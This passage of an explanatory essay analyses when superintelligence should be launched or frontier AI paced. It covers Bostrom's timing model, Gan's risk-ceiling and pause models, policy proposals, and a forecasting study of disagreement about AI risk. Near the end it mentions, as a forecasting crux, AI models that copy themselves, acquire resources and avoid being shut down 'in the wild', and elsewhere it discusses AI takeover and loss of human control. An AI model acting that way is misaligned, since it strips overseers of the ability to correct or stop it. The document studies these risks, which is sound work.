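Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year. The launch should then happen when the risk reaches 19 percent, after about 9.5 years. At that point, another year would reduce the risk by 1.9 percentage points, which equals the right-hand side of the rule.

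If the risk falls at only 1 percent a year, the best delay is zero, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety. If it falls at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year, which leaves 37 percent of the risk after each year, a three-year delay is enough. Long waits therefore make sense only when safety research progresses at a moderate rate or when the initial risk is very high.

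These examples use the formula in Bostrom's Appendix A and agree with his own results. He gives a wait of 9.4 years for a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year (a continuous rate of 10.5 percent). A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reimplemented the model and found one misprint. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the table shows a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

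Another commenter called the 1,400 years arbitrary and argued that a figure of a million or a billion would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, but answered that the claim fails in his fuller models, which discount the future. It also fails in this basic model. An unlimited lifespan makes m₁ zero, but the best delay in the main example falls only from 9.5 to 9.2 years, because once the possible gain in lifespan is very large, the best delay depends on the chance of living to receive it.

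### The same rule with a different standard

Bostrom mentions an earlier model by Damon Binder, from 2021, that uses the impersonal standard. Binder looks for the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving. Superintelligence could protect people from other threats, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so waiting has a cost here too. If λ is the yearly risk of extinction from everything except the launch, the best moment comes when

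rP = λ(1 − P).

This is Bostrom's rule with λ in place of m₀ and without the small m₁. Bostrom's hazard rate is the chance that a given person dies this year, which is 2.5 percent, while Binder's is the chance that everyone dies this year, which he sets at 0.1 percent in an example. The table, again calculated from the two formulas, shows the difference when the launch risk starts at 50 percent.

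| Continuous yearly fall in launch risk | Existing people: launch when risk is | Existing people: best delay | Humanity's survival: launch when risk is | Humanity's survival: best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% (at once) | 0 | 9% | 170 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.5 years | 1% | 39 years |
| 100% | 2.4% | 3 years | 0.1% | 6 years |

In the middle row, the choice of standard alone moves the launch date by about 30 years. A factual disagreement can also move it. Someone who counts only humanity's survival would wait 39 years, but would wait only 17 if they thought other threats carried a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction.

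Binder also warns that new safety techniques could backfire by reducing the risk enough for a self-interested government to launch, but not enough for a launch to be good for humanity. In the middle row, this applies to any risk between 1 and 19 percent.

### What moves the date

Bostrom then adds other premises one at a time. The next table gives his delays for a single case, in which the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

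| Version of the model | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Adding a 3 percent discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Also making life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Also giving extra years diminishing value | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting future years reduces the benefit of a successful launch. At a 3 percent annual rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, while 40 expected years are worth about 18. Success is then less than twice as good as never launching, instead of 35 times as good, so people have more reason to be careful.

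Better quality of life after launch brings the best date forward because every year of waiting is a year without it, but only to a limited extent. If life after launch were ten times as good, the best delay would be 4.1 years, and if it were infinitely good, the delay would still be 3.6 years. A large difference in quality also reverses the effect of discounting. With life ten times as good, adding the 3 percent discount rate shortens the delay from 9.1 to 4.1 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

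Diminishing value means that ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would live 1,390. Bostrom points out that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He uses a curvature of 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. The same kind of number mattered greatly in Jones's models, where it applied to consumption rather than years of life. At 0.26 the value of a longer life has no ceiling, so living for centuries still adds a great deal of value.

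Someone who believes that about 70 years make a full life would put a ceiling on the value of a longer life. The average person in the model is a little over 30 and expects 40 more years, so longer life alone would justify very little risk. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it. He thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

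The best launch date also differs between people. In the example with a continuous rate of 10 percent, someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait less than a month, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years. Poor and sick people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. A prioritarian policy, which gives extra weight to the worst off, therefore tends to favour an earlier date.

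### Why a short, late pause does well

In Bostrom's multiphase model, the risk no longer falls at a steady rate. Progress on safety is moderate until developers are able to build AGI, because researchers don't yet have the system they are trying to make safe. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom assumes that the risk then falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for another year, 5 or 10 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent after that.

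At these rates, the first 1.3 years of a pause remove almost half the risk, and a person has about a 3 percent chance of dying in that time. At the 5 percent rate, the next five years remove less than a quarter of the remaining risk, while the chance of dying in those years is about 12 percent. The best pause is therefore often between a few months and a little over a year, though it reaches about six years in some cases where the risk starts at 80 percent or more.

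Bostrom also considers a planner who can speed up AGI development. Suppose AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year until it arrives. In his model, the planner should get to AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

His assumptions imply that hurrying raises the risk at launch. The planner launches at a risk of 26 percent, while someone who let the five years pass and then paused for just as long would launch at 20 percent. Hurrying gives existing people five years in which fewer of them die. But with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, launching five years earlier avoids only about half a percentage point of extinction risk, so hurrying would lower humanity's overall chance of survival.

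The preference for a late pause also depends on the assumption that safety research makes a burst of progress after AGI arrives. If the research advanced at the same rate before and after AGI, a year of delay would be equally useful at either time. The next model is about how productive this research is.

Another version of the model adds safety tests. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a very dangerous system fails often. But the tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The best plan is a rule for responding to results rather than a fixed date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. People are better off in both scenarios, although Bostrom adds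 that this requires decision-makers willing to act on the results.

In practice nobody can simply choose the date. Bostrom lists many ways an attempt to pause could do harm. A pause that came too early might make people refuse to pause later, when it would help more, and a brief moratorium could turn into a permanent ban. One commenter objected that most of the list describes pauses that fail, which is no argument against one that works. That is true, but a policymaker has to consider how likely a pause is to work or fail.

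### Does the standard decide the answer?

Several commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought its person-affecting standard guaranteed its conclusion. One argued that if only people alive today count, and only AI can make them live for centuries, it follows trivially that humanity should gamble everything on AI. Bostrom replied that, overall, he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

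The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction. He said almost any politician would be horrified by a world where everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died.

In the main example, existing people should still wait 9.5 years, so "trivially" is an overstatement. But the standard determines whether they should launch when the risk of extinction is 19 percent or wait until it falls to 1 percent, and Bostrom never varies the standard in his sensitivity tests.

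The commenter who found the misprint tested a smaller change. With a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date for existing people is in eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait 11 years, which would lower the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6. So a modest concern for future people is enough to make a much later date preferable, even for someone who doesn't adopt the impersonal standard.

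### Descendants and consent

The researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out in the comments that existing people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end and may want to live in a world they understand. A calculation based on years and quality of life leaves most of this out. Bostrom replied that the paper does cover love for children and grandchildren, which favours waiting, but that people also love their parents and grandparents, which favours hurrying. He thinks the two may roughly cancel out. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he may never write.

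Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the cancellation works only among people who are already alive. He cares about later generations, whom the calculation leaves out. He also guesses that most people, if asked, would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom doesn't show that people would accept the risks in his tables either.

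Häggström's other complaint is that Bostrom writes nothing about consent. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree, but not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Kulveit had made a similar point about the surgery analogy, in which a planner seems to decide for the patient. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the options. He also expects that the actual decision will probably not come from an ideally legitimate process, so it is useful to know which option to push for.

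The comparison with a heart patient defends the calculation as advice, but it doesn't establish who may act on it. A heart patient risks only their own life, while a developer who launches superintelligence risks everyone's. If old and young people want different dates, averaging over all of them doesn't entitle anyone to choose for the rest.

### Other routes to a longer life

The case for hurrying is weaker if people can live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom models this possibility by lowering the death rate before launch, and he agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much longer wait. One commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such treatments are in the next few decades, although he examines progress in AI safety in great detail. In his main tables, he therefore in effect assumes that no breakthrough is coming.

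This criticism seems fair, because if ordinary medicine doubled the remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best delay in the main example would rise from 9.5 to about 16 years.

Other readers asked about cryonics, which preserves people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Bostrom replied that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a later launch. He thinks current preservation methods might work, but almost nobody uses them, and progress against ageing has been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed that progress up, which he takes as another reason to place any pause as late as possible.

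### The 97 percent on its own

Kulveit predicted that people would use the paper to support a vague case for acceleration and then retreat to its narrow assumptions when challenged. Bostrom called this plausible and said that staying "on message" was not his strength. Häggström calls the passage on the choice of standard a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown recommendations that readers will naturally draw from the rest. Häggström dreads the thought of policymakers taking the paper literally.

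Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he names the person-affecting standard in the second sentence of the abstract. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post announcing the paper, also quotes that sentence. But he states some conclusions without this condition, such as that surgery is the appropriate analogy. He also writes in the working paper that it "becomes clear" that people will live longer on average if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while in the forum version he writes only that this "becomes plausible".

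When a commenter described a 97 percent risk as acceptable in the simple model, Bostrom replied that this wording could be highly misleading. The figure means only that a launch at that risk would raise average life expectancy, and the average ignores how the years are distributed. As the commenter noted, the simple model does not distinguish between a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a plan that is certain to kill 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom thinks there may be moral reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to advance, but his formula leaves those reasons out.

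## A model of pacing that turns on how productive safety research is

The best launch date in Bostrom's model depends heavily on how fast safety research lowers the risk. Nobody knows that rate, so he tries a range of values. This uncertainty began to matter for policy in 2026, when people inside and outside the AI companies proposed slowing frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) so that safety research could catch up.

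### The proposals

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. Soon afterwards, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" AI development. Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, works at the AI Futures Project. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested four ways for the United States to start at home:

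- A temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could, for example, require companies to spend all their compute (chips and the data centres that run them) on serving customers.
- Minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that companies publish, such as 70 and 25 percent.
- A rule that companies may use a model for AI research only some months after its training ends, perhaps nine.
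- A cap on risk, such as 1 percent existential risk per company per month, which outside assessors would enforce.

They consider the risk cap the best of the four in principle but hard to carry out well. In September, Anthropic's chief executive also argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

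### Two promises

A government that paces its own companies also has to worry about falling behind a foreign rival. It would like to promise both that monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that no advance will arrive too late. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks when a regulator can keep both promises.

Gan's model covers a "takeoff" period that begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months. In the model, a frontier lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Its compute doubles every six months and its own AI systems speed up its research, so the second half of the progress takes about three months.

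Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard of every later model. The monthly hazard of catastrophe, here an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

The first term, h, is the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world for a month. The second is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Both rise with capability, and adding 0.69 to S halves each of them.

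Gan assumes that a month of safety research using the usual 5 percent of the lab's compute adds 0.086 units of knowledge, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the compute used for it, so putting all of the lab's compute into safety research would make learning only 2.74 times as fast.

### Danger from time and danger from progress

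People who agree on the total risk can still disagree about slowing down, because the hazard has two terms. One is the danger from time spent with each model, which grows if the lab goes slower. The other is the danger from each advance, which doesn't depend on speed because the lab takes the same steps either way. Bostrom distinguished these two kinds of danger in 2014, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a similar distinction in their work on growth and existential risk.

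Suppose that at full speed time and progress each contribute 0.2 to the cumulative hazard H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 0.4 means a 33 percent risk. At half speed, the contribution from time doubles, which raises the total to 0.6 and the risk to 45 percent. Slowing down helps only if the additional safety research removes more than a third of that 0.6.

Gan's main scenario divides the danger equally between time and progress along the full-speed path. If safety research achieved nothing, stretching the takeoff from 18 to 30 months by limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would raise the risk from 75 to about 80 percent. Even without useful safety research, a 12-month pause at the very start would lower the risk by almost 5 percentage points, because the earliest model is not very dangerous and the lab would resume with four times as much compute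 and spend less time with the dangerous later models.

That last result holds only if an advance is equally dangerous however fast it happens. If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, a burst of catching up after a pause could increase the risk. This is a common objection to pauses, and it can't be settled by estimating the total risk.

### The minimum productivity

The final model is the hardest to keep below the ceiling. Without any safety knowledge, merely having it in the world would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, or a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. Gan's ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, about 1.6 percent each. The rest is arithmetic:

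1. The hazard is 2.82 / 0.0492, or about 57 times the ceiling. The natural logarithm of 57 is about 4.05, so the lab needs at least 4.05 units of knowledge.
2. With all compute in safety research, it can learn at most 0.086 × 2.74 = 0.236 units a month.
3. It therefore needs at least 4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months.
4. The full-speed takeoff takes 18 months and the deadline allows a delay of 12, which makes 30 months in all. Safety research must be at least 17.2 / 30 = 0.57 times as productive as assumed.

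Below 0.57, no policy can keep both promises. Even if a regulator paused, slowed down or changed the order of the research, the knowledge would not exist in time.

By the same calculation, a twofold disagreement about the productivity of safety research matters much more than a twofold disagreement about the ceiling. Halving the ceiling requires 2.9 more months of learning, which raises the minimum productivity from 0.57 to 0.67. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the lab needs 34 months instead of 17.

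### Learn first, then develop

The 0.57 is calculated as if the lab could spend all 30 months on safety research and still have the final model at the end, which is impossible. To find out what would work, Gan constructs a policy called learn-then-replay. For the first year, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and its capability does not change. It then follows the original 18-month schedule.

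Compute quadruples during the wait, so the capability research that would have taken half of it a year earlier takes only an eighth in the second phase. The other seven-eighths can go into safety research.

Gan finds that this policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At 0.69, the lab gains 1.96 units of knowledge in the first year and 2.78 during development, for a total of 4.74. That is enough to halve the hazard one more time than the 4.05 units would. The lab needs the extra halving because it is still advancing at full pace when it reaches the final model. It is not known whether any policy works between 0.57 and 0.69.

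At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, while full speed would carry a risk of about 88 percent by Gan's formulas. At the higher, assumed productivity, the risks are 2 percent with learn-then-replay and 75 percent at full speed.

Customers would receive no AI services for 30 months and, over five years, would lose 13 percent of the value that full speed would have given them. If a regulator could rule out anything below the assumed productivity, a lab could learn for only 7.5 months and keep serving customers during development. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of that value, with a risk of 8 percent. In the model, compute keeps doubling whatever the lab does, but a real company with no customers for two and a half years might struggle to pay for that growth.

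The policy also depends on knowledge gained from weak models still applying to strong ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless during the takeoff, learn-then-replay requires research to be 1.07 times as productive as assumed. Bostrom favours a late pause for a similar reason.

The best time for a 12-month pause depends on the same premise. If knowledge lasts and productivity stays constant, it is best to pause at once. If half the knowledge fades and the research becomes three times as productive by the end, it is best to start after about nine months. Waiting until then leaves a 27 percent risk, against 30 percent for pausing at once, so choosing the wrong date adds little risk compared with not pausing. A late pause can still break the promise to keep monthly risk below a ceiling, because at full speed the lab exceeds that ceiling after 13 months and later research can't undo that.

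### Where the numbers come from

| Input or result | Source |
|---|---|
| Full-speed takeoff takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Outside risk assessment with a government cap lowers the risk to about 40 percent | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| A rival needs about 12 months to catch up with a halted leader | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Achieving that 40 percent is like pausing for 12 months at the start while compute stands still | Gan's interpretation |
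| The ceiling is 0.0492 a month | Gan's choice, so that obeying it by slowing down takes exactly the 12 months available |
| Compute doubles every six months; half the danger comes from time; knowledge does not fade | Gan's assumptions |
| A ceiling and a deadline together require a minimum productivity | Derived |
| The minimum is 0.57, and 0.69 is enough | Derived, but only for the inputs above |

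The general result holds for any numbers, as long as the speed of learning has a limit. But 0.57 and 0.69 are fractions of a productivity level that Gan derived from the AI Futures Project's guess about an untried policy. At 0.57, a month of research at the usual share removes 4.8 percent of all later hazard. Nobody has measured whether today's research does better or worse than that. According to Gan, Amodei argues that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but a regulator can't get a number from that argument.

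Other inputs change the result moderately. If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, the minimum falls to 0.50, and learn-then-replay works at 0.59 or above. With the AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent a month per company, the minimum would be about 0.64.

### The same requirement for different probabilities of doom

Many people think 75 percent is far too high. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the risk of takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. If the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk, the required productivity is the same for all of these figures, because the calculation uses only the ratio of the final model's hazard to the ceiling, which stays at 57.

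The last column of this table applies Gan's formula to a different case, in which everyone keeps the same ceiling.

| Risk at full speed | Ceiling scaled to match, per month | Minimum productivity | Minimum if the ceiling stays at 4.92 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.92% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 1.02% | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.37% | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.18% | 0.57 | 0.11 |

Two people with very different probabilities of doom can agree on what safety research has to achieve only if the less worried one wants a much stricter ceiling. Someone who expects a 5 percent risk would have to ask for a ceiling 27 times lower than the one chosen by someone who expects 75 percent. If both have to use the same fixed ceiling, as they probably would under a law, they disagree again, because at the assumed productivity of safety research, the person with the 5 percent estimate would expect even full-speed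 development to stay within it.

### What a year of delay buys

Amodei and Lifland both want to slow AI down but disagree about how much time would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks the United States will probably need an international agreement. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough.

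Gan's formula for a pause at the start of the takeoff shows how different estimates of safety research's productivity could lead them to disagree. The table gives the remaining risk, assuming that the risk at full speed is 75 percent, compute stays constant during the pause, and safety research continues at its usual share.

| Productivity of safety research | One-year pause | Two-year pause | Three-year pause |
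|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gan's figure | 57% | 41% | 29% |
| Gan's figure | 40% | 18% | 8% |
| Twice Gan's figure | 17% | 4% | 2% |

Someone who believes the bottom row can reasonably hope that "an extra year or two" will be enough, while someone who believes the top row will want a treaty. Either could move to the other's position without changing their estimate of the danger at full speed. They could also disagree about what risk counts as very small, which is a separate question about values.

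### Can anyone enforce a risk ceiling?

A cap on monthly risk works only if somebody can estimate that risk. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody can yet make a convincing case, even in theory, that a dangerously capable model is safe, and that assessors under pressure to continue would probably approve dangerous models on weak grounds. The post appeared on the AI Futures Project's blog less than four months after the group's August post called the cap its best guess at the ideal system. The two positions are compatible, because the August post also said that the cap would need more preparation than the other options.

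Westover also objects to waiting until danger is near, and compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. As a stopgap, he would restrict the compute that companies use for AI research or bar them from using recent models in that research.

If the law fixes the shares of compute, everyone knows in advance how late each advance will be, but the remaining risk depends on how productive safety research is. A ceiling fixes the monthly risk instead, so the delay grows if safety research is less productive than assumed. At half the assumed productivity, a lab that obeys Gan's ceiling by slowing down falls 25 months behind instead of 12.

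The slower lab could even end up with a higher total risk. If full speed still carries a 75 percent risk in that case, the slower lab faces 82 percent, because its lower monthly hazard adds up over many more months. A lab that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 permitted months would face 77 percent. The promise that sounds safest therefore guarantees rather little about total risk.

### Adding a rival

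In the model so far, the rival only sets a deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which at first account for 81 percent of its progress. If only the leader stops, the follower has fewer and fewer ideas left to pick up as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

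A leader that slows down alone can lower its own risk but still raise the world's risk. In Gan's example, this happens with a monthly risk ceiling and with a lag on the models used for research. Both delay the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, which lets the follower catch up when the systems are most dangerous. Reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly.

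If both countries pause, neither falls behind the other and both gain from the lower risk, but each would still like to advance in secret. Gan finds that they can sustain an agreement when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Even then, a race remains a possible outcome.

Such an agreement gets harder to keep over time. Compute continues to grow during the pause, so a country that cheated could reach the frozen frontier sooner and leave the other less time to respond. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the beginning but only 5.7 after two years. In the example, monitoring becomes too expensive once this time falls below 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also do safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months,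 while doubling the cost rules it out from the start.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. Those five years are nearly twice the longest of these periods. This doesn't show that the plan would fail, because the periods depend on Gan's assumptions about what each country stands to gain and how quickly it can respond. But a defender of Plan A has to explain why monitoring would be much cheaper than in the example, or how the treaty would stop compute from growing. Two people who agree on everything about alignment could still disagree about this.

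Related models isolate other premises. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whom Gan cites, study how a race depends on what each side knows about the other's capabilities and on how decisive winning would be. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider uncertainty about how society will learn of a technology's dangers, and find that a speed limit that adapts to what people discover gives the best guarantee.

### What six weeks buys

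At the end of November 2026, Amodei published a second essay on pacing. He proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also put off the first large stage of building its next model, pretraining, by at least six weeks.

Lifland reported the next day that, according to the AI Futures Project's modelling, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The main assumption is that the company's research and development continues during the delay, so one training run is late but most of the work towards future models goes on. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

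| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | 2 weeks to AI that fully automates AI research, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two points |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capability research from January 2027 | about a year to the "intelligence explosion" |

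The first three rows are Lifland's medians, and he stresses that those for the 60–90 day wait are highly uncertain. In estimating them, he assumed that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. The last row is a rough estimate from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They doubt that a year would be enough to prevent a takeover.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's takeoff model and got a similar result for superintelligence, which a 14-day wait would delay by 37 days. They say the delay is short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. All these estimates depend on the AI Futures Project's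 account of how quickly AI speeds up AI research, which critics dispute.

Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's position to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), written after the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85, though he himself wants the car to stop.

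In Gan's model, a delay is worth as much as the safety knowledge it produces, so its length is only part of what matters. In the scenario with a 75 percent risk, a one-month pause at the start with the usual safety effort lowers the risk by about 3 percentage points, so three days would lower it by about 0.3 points. The six weeks could lower it considerably more than that if Anthropic did safety research with the compute it had set aside for pretraining, or less if it used that compute for other capability research.

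## Two studies of what the two sides disagree about

The models so far show what two people could disagree about, and two studies have examined what people who argue about AI risk do disagree about. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, which brought sceptical and worried forecasters together to search for their cruxes. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular podcast.

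### Eight weeks of argument

The institute had held a forecasting tournament in 2022. The median AI expert there gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent, and neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments for concern. Rosenberg and colleagues tested that suspicion with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. A journal version of the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

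The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned group. Over eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They each tried to summarise the other's view and then propose cruxes. This produced about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into forecasting questions.

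The question behind all of these was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless would count in Carlsmith's chain but not under this definition. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65 to 55 percent because they had come to expect more takeovers that people survive.

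| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason that had little to do with what their opponents said.

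The sceptics revised their forecasts in both directions. One, who started at one in 100 million, said on a call that there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic then realised that this made the present forecast too low, and multiplied it by ten. This reasoning is sound because a consistent forecaster's present figure equals the average of the figures they expect to hold later.

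In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that the groups did not simply misunderstand each other, but describe it as "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer for a study of 22 hand-picked people. Rosenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarise it.

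### How much a question is worth

To rank the proposed cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues needed a measure of how much an answer would move someone. Let U stand for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and C for a "yes" to the proposed question. Their value of information is

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U given not C), P(U)),

where

KL(q, p) = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

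KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here with logarithms to base 10. It is zero if the new forecast q equals the old forecast p, and grows as they move apart. A question scores well if it has a reasonably likely answer that would move the forecast a lot.

They illustrate the size of these scores with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25 percent. A question has a 20 percent chance of a yes, which would lower the forecast to 6.2 percent. A no would raise it to 29.7 percent. The calculation goes as follows:

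1. A yes is worth KL(0.062, 0.25) = 0.0536.
2. A no is worth KL(0.297, 0.25) = 0.0025.
3. The value of information is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127.
4. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.244, so this question provides about 5 percent of the maximum.

That was typical of each person's best question. The median was 5.3 percent of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5 percent among the sceptics.

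The percentages, which express each score as a share of the most that the forecaster could learn, are a better guide than the raw scores. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent. Yet the raw formula gives the second move almost nine times as much weight as the first, while the percentages give the first about six times as much as the second.

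These scores measure how much an answer changes a forecast, whereas the value of information in Ann's and Cara's cases was an improvement in a decision. An answer can change a forecast without improving a decision. If the participant's figures stand for the risk of proceeding, both 6.2 and 29.7 percent are above Ann's threshold of 3.9 percent, so the answer would not change the choice. In the matching example for a sceptic, the forecast moves from 1 percent to either 3.37 or 0.41 percent. All three figures are below the threshold, so that choice would not change either.

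### The best shared crux

A question can move both people a great deal without bringing them together. The second measure, value of discrimination, is the pair's present disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect after the answer:

VOD = D(now) − [P(C) × D(if yes) + P(not C) × D(if no)].

D is the sum of the KL divergences between their forecasts in both directions. Since the two people usually differ on P(C) as well, the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they can expect to end up closer together, and a negative result further apart.

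The best shared crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can do three things: make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". It was the strongest for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The table shows Rosenberg and colleagues' main example, a pair given the aliases Blake and Yael.

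| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The combined chance of a yes is 22 percent, and the expected disagreement falls by 5.35 percent, or about one of the 22.7 percentage points. A yes would increase the disagreement between Blake and Yael. They can expect to converge only because a no is more likely and would reassure Yael.

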